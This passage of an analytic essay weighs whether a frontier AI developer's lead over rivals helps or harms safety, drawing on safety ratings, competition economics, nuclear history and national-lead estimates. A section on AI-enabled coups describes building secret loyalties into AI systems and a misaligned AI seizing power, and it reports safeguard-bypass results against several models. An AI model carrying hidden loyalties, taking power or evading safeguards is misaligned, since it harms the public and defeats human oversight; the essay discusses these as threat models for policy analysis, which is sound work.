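Amodei presents the delay as part of a pattern, writing that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but notes that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Holding Claude back in 2022 and delaying the next model in 2026 support Amodei's account, but Anthropic's decision to drop its old promise to pause weakens it, at least as a sign of what the company would do under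 more pressure.

Google showed less sign of slowing down. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had praised Amodei's September essay, but the company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source. Praising coordinated restraint doesn't oblige a company to slow down alone. By early December it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would lose ground to Google or OpenAI.

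### Safety ratings of leaders and followers

The companies with the best models also get the best safety grades. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Scores for most of these companies had changed only modestly since the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

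| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The index compares companies by their place in the race, while the margin argument is about the distance between them, so the table doesn't show that being ahead makes a company careful. The three best-rated companies were close rivals of one another the whole time. If close pursuit alone made developers careless, those three should have been rated poorly.

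A company's wealth could produce the same pattern even if its lead had no effect. A rich company can afford both more chips and more safety researchers, and it has large customers who ask about safety. Causation might also run the other way, with Anthropic near the front partly because it is careful. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and good researchers make better models.

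The institute relies on published documents and a survey, so a company that publishes little will get a low grade even if it does more than outsiders can see. NDTV reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. Mistral said the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open models. The institute also hopes the grades will embarrass companies into doing better, which gives it a reason to mark severely, though severe marking would affect every company.

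FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a narrower test that relies less on company documents. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Google is close to the front and has more money than either Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither being behind nor lacking money explains its result.

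How a company treats safety seems to depend more on who runs it and what they prioritize than on its position relative to its rivals. OpenAI ranked first on the Epoch index both when the institute published its 2025 scores and when it stopped collecting evidence for the 2026 edition, but Anthropic had the higher safety score both times. xAI's Grok 4 was almost level with OpenAI's best model in the summer of 2025, and xAI still got a D.

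## Whether a secure lead funds safety or breeds complacency

A developer that is comfortably ahead could work less hard for a while and still be first. The margin argument depends on the developer using this slack for safety. But it could also relax, by developing more slowly or taking less care, or press its advantage, by racing further ahead or using its AI to gain power over others. During its year in front with GPT-4, OpenAI apparently gave its safety team much less computing power than it had promised, so a lead does not guarantee that a developer will put more resources into safety.

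### Why slack might pay for safety

A leading developer can charge more while nobody else sells anything as good, and the money can pay for safety researchers and chips. The leader can also hire good people, because many researchers want to work with the best models. It can leave a release date open until its testers are satisfied, whereas a company that expects a rival's launch next month will want its testers to finish before then. Bostrom's, Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's arguments all rely mainly on this extra time.

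In a related argument about innovation, the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in 1942 that a system that makes full use of its possibilities at every moment may do worse in the long run than one that never does (quoted in Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*). He thought that large firms were better able to pay for research, and that the prospect of temporary market power gave them a reason to do it.

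A rich AI developer can afford safety research, but its reason to do it is weaker because a company that prevents a global catastrophe keeps very little of the benefit, however large its market share. Shapiro uses the word *appropriability* for how much of an innovation's benefit the innovator can keep.

### Why a leader might relax

The economist John Hicks gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in 1935: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Alchian and Kessel quote the reasoning behind it in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (1962). Profit hardly changes near the most profitable level of output, so a monopolist, a firm with no competitors, loses little by not trying very hard to find that level.

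Carelessness can cost a monopolist very little. Suppose each unit costs 60 to make, and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. A monopolist earns the most by charging 80, which sells 20 units for a profit of 400. If it carelessly charges 78, it sells 22 units and earns 396, so a 10% error in output reduces its profit by 1%. A firm with many competitors could lose all its customers by getting its price wrong by the same amount.

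Alchian and Kessel doubted that capital markets would let a monopolist's managers pass up profits, since someone else could buy the firm and run it more profitably. They expected slack to last where something stops a firm from keeping its profits, such as a regulator or the fear of one, because managers then lose nothing by spending the money inside the firm on things they like. Their examples include lavish offices, shorter hours and agreeable colleagues. A manager who worries about AI might want a large safety team. Managers' freedom to pursue something other than profit can therefore lead to both complacency and safety spending.

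Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why even a rational monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm. The monopolist already earns profits, and the profits from an invention would partly replace them. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

In the hypothetical market, an invention that cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 10 raises the monopolist's profit from 400 to 2,025, a gain of 1,625. An outside inventor who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry would gain the full 2,025, because they had no existing profits to replace. If the invention only cuts the cost to 50, the monopolist gains 225 and the outside inventor 400. The monopolist's incentive to innovate is therefore 20% weaker for the large invention and 44% weaker for the small one.

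This is a poor description of a leading AI company. New generations of models are often large improvements, for which the replacement effect is relatively weak. Arrow was also describing a monopolist that nobody can challenge. He considered a temporary monopoly in a market that new firms can still enter to be closer to competition, and a lead of a few months is temporary. *Product Innovation Incentives* adds that his ranking can reverse for new products. In its model, a monopolist that sells both the old product and the new one has more reason to innovate than a firm whose rival sells the old product, provided the new one is better. The replacement effect better describes Google before ChatGPT, because a chatbot threatened its income from search advertising.

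A leader that works very hard can also be complacent if it is overconfident. It may overestimate its lead because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models, or it may trust safety methods that don't work. A close rival gives some protection against bad methods. If two companies test similar models in different ways and one finds a dangerous ability that the other missed, the second company has a reason to test again. A company with the only model of its kind gets no such warning unless it lets outsiders test the model.

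A developer with a secure lead also has no close rival to make its safety practices look poor. Amodei has often said that Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence that this can happen. But this pressure is strongest when rivals are close enough for customers and staff to have a real choice, and the margin argument treats that closeness as dangerous. Two of the three conditional promises in Anthropic's own policy similarly depend on competitors having good safeguards. If Anthropic were far ahead, competitors' safeguards for their weaker models would seldom give it much to match.

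Under Shapiro's principle of *contestability*, a firm has more reason to improve its product if the improvement would win or protect sales. If customers care about safety, a secure leader has less reason to improve it, because most customers would stay anyway. If customers don't care about safety, even a close rival gives a developer no reason to improve it. Competition is therefore most useful for the kinds of safety that customers can see, and probably does little for precautions against a rare catastrophe.

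### What economists have measured

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested how competition affects innovation, using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 firms in 17 industries, all listed on the London Stock Exchange. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those cited by later patents. They measured competition by profit margins, since a firm with strong competitors can't charge much more than its costs.

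Aghion and colleagues found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. In their preferred estimate, patenting peaks at an average profit margin of about 5%. Compared with that peak, the estimate implies that an industry would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents at a 10% margin and about 31% fewer at a 1% margin. Successful innovation can itself raise margins, so they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market, and found a similar pattern.

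In a model of two firms, firms that are level innovate to get ahead of each other, and they try harder when competition leaves them less profit. A laggard tries less hard when competition is fierce, because catching up would only bring it level with a strong rival. If one innovation halves costs and the laggard can't copy anything for free, moving from the weakest competition in the model to the strongest raises the effort of level firms by 41% and lowers the laggard's by 20%.

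The leader in this model never innovates because the model assumes that the laggard learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances. The leader can never be more than one step ahead, so it would gain nothing by innovating. Its inaction therefore doesn't prove that a secure lead breeds complacency. Leading AI companies behave differently, since OpenAI has often broken its own records.

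In the British data, productivity gaps between the best firm and the others were also larger in more competitive industries, so strong competition can create leads as well as threaten them.

*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Participants could pay for research that moved their technology up a step, and competition was fiercer when two level firms earned less. Fiercer competition made level firms invest significantly more and lagging firms invest less. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the British data because the experimenters controlled the amount of competition, though a laboratory game differs greatly from a real industry. The result for lagging firms agrees with the race models in which followers give up. But these findings cover only level and lagging firms, so they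 don't show how hard a secure leader would work.

### Relaxing about speed and relaxing about danger

Even if a secure leader does innovate less, safety could benefit, because a company that is complacent about speed reaches dangerous capabilities later, even without intending to pause. But if the company is complacent about hazards, it will be less prepared for those capabilities when it reaches them.

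Suppose a leader working at full speed is 18 months from the critical capability, and its safety team completes one month's worth of work each month. The leader is far enough ahead to relax by 25% without losing first place.

| What the leader relaxes about | Reaches the critical capability after | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 18 months' worth |
| Capability only | 24 months | 24 months' worth |
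| Capability and safety | 24 months | 18 months' worth |
| Safety only | 18 months | 13.5 months' worth |

If a leader slows its capability and safety work equally, it reaches the same capability six months later with no more safety work done. The delay still helps if universities or governments use the time, but the leader's own system is safer only if capability work slows more than safety work. Safety work seems likelier to slow more, because customers and investors notice when a model stops improving, while a neglected hazard can stay hidden for years. Research on innovation can't settle which slows more, because patents measure only something like capability work.

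### Two cases from the nuclear age

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb, began largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist working on the bomb at Los Alamos, left at the end of the year when he learned that the Germans had given up. He was apparently the only scientist to leave for that reason.

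The project did not slow down when Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than in the period that followed. This is limited evidence against Bostrom's view that the Allies would have gone more slowly had they known the truth about Germany, because by then the United States had already built the expensive plants and was still at war with Japan. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If he remembered correctly, at least one person in charge had found a new use for the lead before the original reason for the race had gone.

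The accidents at Los Alamos after the fighting ended look more like complacency. On 21 August 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was experimenting alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a heavy brick onto a plutonium core. The burst of radiation killed him. Nine months later, during a demonstration, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to keep a metal shell from closing around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died too. The laboratory switched from doing such experiments by hand to remote control only after this second accident.

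No other country was close to a bomb, so Los Alamos could easily have taken more time. Its habits formed in the wartime rush and continued after the rush ended. Two accidents are weak evidence about organisations in general, but an AI company that cuts corners in a close race could also keep cutting them after it pulls ahead.

The Americans also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 US intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Counting from the first American test in July 1945, the lead lasted about four years, rather than the eight implied by the mid-1953 estimate. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped shorten it. A country that had planned to spend six of the expected eight years on safety would have lost its lead with a third of that work unfinished.

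During those four years, the United States tried to use its lead to make the world safer. In June 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. In Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China, the leader would also offer terms from a position of strength, and the deal could fail for the same reason.

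Work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb went slowly. After the Soviet test, President Truman ordered it to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The United States had not hurried while its lead seemed secure, which probably delayed a more dangerous weapon. But it had also been complacent about the size of that lead, and the shock of losing it restarted the race.

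### A lead large enough to seize power

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted to threaten the Soviets with war if they refused international control of nuclear weapons. The United States had few bombs at first, and a war of conquest would have needed the cooperation of millions of soldiers and officials.

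Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. Political and military leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that other people rely on, such as military robots. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

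A company has exclusive access to the most capable AI only while it keeps its lead. In the earlier example of a six-month lead, suppose the leader goes at full speed and then holds its system back for testing until its rival catches up. A few people in one company then control the world's most capable AI for six months. If the leader runs 20% slower from the start, they control it for only six weeks. Pausing late gives safety researchers the best systems to study, but it also gives anyone in the company who wants power more time to use them.

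People who used AI to seize power could lose control to it. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, which would give a misaligned system a much better chance of taking power for itself. If so, a leading developer that tried to seize power would also give up the safety its lead could have provided.

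A close race also has dangers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview will spread to other companies and eventually to open models. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's politics, for example by attacking important digital infrastructure at the right moment. But disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it, and a government with comparable AI has some means of defence. One developer with a long lead probably poses a greater risk of a lasting seizure of power than a close race does.

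All of this concerns AI more capable than today's, and past coups give little guidance on how likely such an attempt would be. But the case for a safety buffer also assumes more capable AI. If AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe by accident, it will probably also be useful to someone who wants to take over.

### What pushes a leader one way or the other

If slack goes to whatever managers value, their beliefs matter a great deal. Managers who think a catastrophe is very unlikely have little reason to slow down. Those who take the danger seriously are more likely to pay for safety work, but their fear can also justify seizing power. A chief executive who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that only their own company is careful, has a reason to stop anyone else from building it. Bostrom's suggestion that a frontrunner use its lead to prevent the launch of less desirable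 AI relies on global coordination, but an impatient leader might try to do the same by force.

Some outside checks on AI developers conflict with a long lead. Davidson et al. recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments increase oversight of these projects and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But sharing a model gives rivals more to copy, and a government can't buy equally good systems from several suppliers if one company is a year ahead of the others. The conflict is smaller if the leader shares its model, under strict security, with people who don't compete with it, such as government auditors. These outsiders could also give the second opinion on safety methods that a leader without close rivals lacks.

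Developers are likeliest to accept such limits before anyone knows who will be ahead. Suppose five companies have equal chances of gaining a long lead. Being free to use it however they like would be worth 100 to the winner and would cost each of the others 50. Before the race is decided, each company can expect

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20

from leaving the winner free, so all five should prefer a rule that binds whoever wins. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it would rather have the 100.

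The rule also has to hold if the winner later changes its mind. OpenAI promised computing power to its safety team when it was already ahead, but it kept control of the chips. If it had given an outside body the chips, or the money to rent them, the team's access would not have depended on later decisions inside the company. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is well ahead has a similar weakness, because the company interprets the promise itself and can rewrite it.

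### Whether there is a best size of lead

The inverted U relates profit margins to patents, so although it might suggest that a middling lead is best for safety, it can't show how many months that lead should be. A rough answer depends on how long the safety work takes, plus a reserve in case the developer has misjudged its lead, and on how far ahead a developer must be before it could seize power. If the safety work takes six months, including the reserve, and seizing power takes a lead of 12, a lead between the two is long enough for safety and too short for a takeover. If seizing power takes a lead of only four months, any lead long enough for the safety work is also long enough for a takeover.

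Aschenbrenner's own figures leave little or no room between a lead long enough to cover a safety delay and one that would bring military dominance. He puts the first at about six months and the second at a year or possibly less. His "healthy lead" of two years is well above both. He wouldn't consider that a mistake, since he was writing about countries and wants the democracies to be dominant. Such a lead is much harder to defend when it belongs to a company that nobody elected.

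A developer also couldn't be sure its lead was inside the range. In 1949, American intelligence was wrong about the country's lead by a factor of two. With the same margin of error, a company that believes it is nine months ahead could be anywhere from 4.5 to 18 months ahead. The shorter lead might be too little for the safety work, and the longer one might be more than enough to seize power. Audits and outside control of safety resources would help whether the lead was too short or too long, so they are probably a better aim than any particular size of lead.

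## A company's lead and a country's lead

Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, which is in the same country, and eight months ahead of company C, which is abroad. A's *company lead* is two months, because B is its closest rival. The *national lead*, the gap between the two countries' best developers, is eight months. If A slows down alone, it can delay by at most two months before B overtakes it. If A and B slow down together, by agreement or because the law requires it, A can delay by up to eight months before C overtakes it.

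B would get less from such a deal because it is only six months ahead of C. If both companies stopped today, C would pass B after six months and A after eight. B might be more willing if A let it catch up first. A would stop for two months while B kept working, and then both would stop for six months. Fudenberg and Koh's leader waits for its rival in much the same way, giving up its own lead.

A and B could also continue at a slower pace. Suppose that at full speed A is 24 months from the critical capability, B is 26 months away and C is 32. If A slows down alone, it can cut its pace by about 8% and still arrive as early as B, or by 25% if it only has to keep up with C. A rule that slowed A and B equally could cut their pace by about 19% before B fell behind C.

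Every domestic developer has to take part. If a third company, three months behind A, ignored the deal, the limit would drop from eight months to three. Even with full domestic participation, A and B can't get more than eight months unless C slows down too.

The example is close to Amodei's figures. According to Freedom Bunker, he writes in his second pacing essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

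### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models is based on their release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to account for unreleased models, bringing the gap to nine months, because Chinese companies tend to rush their models out while American companies hold theirs back.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, bases its estimate on computing power instead. As ChinaTalk describes it, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. IFP estimates that distillation halves this lead to 6.5 months, which is close to Epoch's figure.

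The agreement is mildly reassuring because the methods differ, but there is little evidence on distillation. The figures also no longer agree once unreleased models are counted. If the true gap is nine months and copying has shortened it by at least 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without copying, compared with IFP's figure of 13 months.

Brookings' *competing ai strategies for the us and china* puts China's lag behind the United States at "several months or more". In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin describes Chinese models as level with the best American ones or "only 3 to 6 months" behind.

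| Estimate | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months | Public release dates, averaged since 2023 |
| ChinaTalk | 9 months | Epoch's figure plus two months for unreleased models |
| IFP | 6.5 months | 13 months expected from computing power, minus 6.5 for distillation |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tests of two Chinese open-weight models |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgement |
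| Hu | 3 to 6 months | None given |

CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was well below the strongest American models at hacking is compatible with any row of the table.

The gap also depends on the task. The measurement company Larridin, cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), found that some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models kept their advantage on the most complex tasks, which are probably more relevant to a critical capability, so an average over ordinary work would understate the national lead.

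### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay can be read as a plan for moving from a company's lead to a country's lead, and then beyond it. The plan has three steps, which Amodei says companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as one from METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.
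- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and has since begun. By itself, this uses up hardly any of a company's lead. It helps with pacing because a company has little reason to slow down with a rival unless someone can tell it whether the rival is really slowing down.

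The national lead matters in the second step. Kumari reports Amodei's view that the lead over China limits how much the democracies can slow down. If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he considers a significant national security risk. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that he told CBS News the hardest dilemma was what to do if China refused to slow down while Western companies did.

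For the third step, Amodei suggests a ladder of agreements. According to Kumari, the lowest rung would prohibit certain dangerous uses of AI. Above that come testing models for acute risks, a global standards body and possibly a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A broad deal to slow AI development substantially would be much harder, because each side would gain so much by cheating. Amodei wants any agreement to be either strongly verifiable or narrow enough that cheating would not give either side an existential military advantage. According to *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, he warns against being naive, because China might gain geopolitical dominance if it quietly stopped holding back while the democracies continued to do so.

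If America's lead is 6 to 12 months, the second step can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. America would have to widen it, or China would have to join in, and he wants to try both.

### A law for every American company

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the law's five principles in full.

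1. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before its release. They would also have to publish serious incidents.
2. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a model's release or its training and use inside the company.
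3. Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
4. A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
5. Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they didn't, the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

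The fourth principle's 90-day wait would shorten the lead by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 20% faster, three months of work with the old one would achieve as much as two and a half with the new one, so the wait would lose half a month. If the new model would double the pace of research, the wait would lose a month and a half. With two such models a year, the loss would be three months a year, nearly half of a seven-month national lead. The loss is greatest when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when Amodei most wants people to have time to study each model.

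The fifth principle has no such limit, so A and B might have to stop for as long as it took to make their models safe, even if C overtook them both. Amodei's reasoning about China implies that the authorities would let them resume before C overtook them, but someone would have to decide when to do so, with the same poor information about C that A has about its rivals today.

Some critics want a stricter law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a pause or ban partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first. A ban that applied only to American companies would delay such AI by no more than the United States' lead over other countries, so supporters of a ban also need an agreement with China or some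 means of stopping China from building it.

### Getting rivals to slow down together

If A and B agreed between themselves to train their models more slowly, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back a product, which antitrust law is meant to prevent. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits.

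A waiver would let companies act before Congress does, but they could abuse it. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve their products could also discuss prices, or how to keep newcomers out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's claim that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Freedom Bunker reports a similar complaint about Amodei's proposed law from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up. He thinks that rules only rich labs can afford to follow would "close the club behind them", and that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

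A law avoids some of these problems. It can bind each company separately, so A and B don't have to agree, and a court can enforce it against a company that changes its mind. Amodei's version would also exempt start-ups far from the frontier. It would still burden a new company that was catching up, though for safety's sake that is when the company should start following the rules.

The commercial rivalry would continue under either arrangement. B might accept a rule that kept it two months behind A if it believed safety required this, but its investors would probably prefer a rule that let it catch up. Companies would also disagree about which inputs to limit, because a cap on computing power hurts the company with the most chips and a limit on using AI in research hurts the one with the best model.

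### What safety would cost the national lead

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten before 2026, argues that safety rules cost too little to matter. Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power, which he thinks is worth a lead of one to two years.

To estimate what the rules would cost, Alexander looks at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively. He allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is at most a thousandth of the $25 to $75 billion he gives for training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity,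 staff and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%, and he adds another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

If training costs rise by 2%, America can train models 10 / 1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's instead of ten times as large. Under Alexander's own assumption that a tenfold advantage is worth 12 to 24 months, the loss comes to

log₁₀(1.02) × (12 to 24 months) = 0.10 to 0.21 months,

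which is three to six days.

Other estimates broadly support his compute ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, Forethought, 2026) puts it at nine to one, IFP puts it at 16 to one for the top labs, and Bogaart and colleagues' count since 2022 gives about seven to one. Using any of these would barely change his result. He may slightly overstate the lead in time that the ratio provides, since IFP's estimate of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage implies about 11 months for a tenfold one.

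The cost of the rules has changed much more. A figure of 1 to 2% may be right for publishing policies and running tests, but not for the restraint Amodei now proposes. OpenAI's new monitoring alone could add about 10% to a training run if half the run needs it. The table converts several changes into months, using IFP's rate and the upper end of Alexander's.

| Change | If a tenfold advantage is worth 11 months | If it is worth 24 months |
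|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 3 days | 6 days |
| Monitoring adds 10% | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| American companies give up half their computing power | 3.3 months | 7.2 months |
| America's advantage falls from 10 to 1.7 | 8 months | 18 months |

The months in the third row would be subtracted from a measured lead of about seven months, because copying has already removed the rest of the lead that America's chips should have given it. Giving up half of the computing power for safety would therefore use up between half and all of that lead. Alexander allowed for this case when he wrote that stronger rules might one day slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant reply.

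The last row, on chip sales, uses an IFP projection that Alexander cites of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about 1.7 times as much if the government allowed a proposed sale of advanced chips. These ratios cover only one year's new chips, so the full loss of America's lead would take a few years to appear. That loss is still far larger than the loss from any rule he considered, which supports his complaint that people who oppose safety rules because of China often support selling it chips.

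### Spending the lead without losing it

ChinaTalk concludes that America could slow down considerably without an agreement and probably stay ahead. If the law limited computing power or the use of AI in research, American companies would lose some of their lead, but less than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If the law instead delayed the release of finished models by six months, Chinese companies would also wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change.

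Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks America's real advantage over China is its computing power, which is years ahead, while its lead in research is only a few months. If America slowed down and lost the research lead, it would still have the chips. He estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, the same relation between computing power and research speed as in Gan's model.

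On these figures, the American lab could match its counterpart's pace with about 29% (1 / 3.5) of its computing power and use the other 71% for safety work or customers. If it used 57% of its computing power for research, twice as much as its counterpart, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow, with 43% left over.

The drop from nine to 3.5 matters because America's chips belong to several competing companies, and no single lab can use all of them. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when America can't. If four equally large Chinese labs did so, they would have four units of computing power to the American lab's 3.5, and the American lab's advantage would be gone. The American companies could respond by pooling theirs, but that would again require the government's permission and considerable trust between rivals.

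He also points out that racing causes delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might not be much slower overall. This is plausible for pauses of a few weeks, but less so for a six-month pause.

These calculations could also prove wrong if China steals a model's weights. Parrack writes that the labs are not on track to keep out a hostile state, and that the American lead is illusory if China can copy the models overnight. Slower development would give the labs time to improve their security.

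### Widening the lead with export controls

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Amodei later hoped to gain about the same amount of extra time. In the paper's favourable scenario for 2028, China does not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

The paper's case rests mainly on chips. Chinese manufacturers lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and they can't make enough of the fast memory that AI needs. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese labs blame export controls for their chip shortage, and that one Chinese cloud executive called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge".

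Anthropic wants the government to close the remaining gaps in the controls, including smuggling and renting. The controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. The paper cites a study estimating that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei asks for the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in his November essay. According to Kumari, Amodei thinks measures of this kind could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

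The paper also applies the margin argument to countries. It argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety work, and governments will hesitate to pass safety rules. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

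That comparison involves one Chinese model from 2025. FAR.AI's newer test also found weak safeguards at Google and xAI, so a company's domestic rivals may not be careful either. A country's lead is useful for safety only if the companies that hold it are more cautious than their rival abroad, and caution varies widely between companies.

The paper recommends restricting chips, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, all three of which would extend the lead. It doesn't propose giving up any of that lead. Four months later Amodei also wanted to slow down. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", which taken literally would rule out giving up any of it to slow down. Presumably he means as large as possible given the pacing that safety requires, but a government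 could easily remember only "as large as possible".

### A government that wants to keep the lead

President Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. According to Kumari, Trump said America was ahead of China and had to stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China led.

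A serious argument supports this position. If a small lead could decide a war, and nobody knows how large the lead is, giving up even one month of it might lose the war. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He and Trump both want to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about whether the United States can spare any of its lead.

Let N be the national lead and K the lead that the government insists on keeping. A and B can then spend

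N − K

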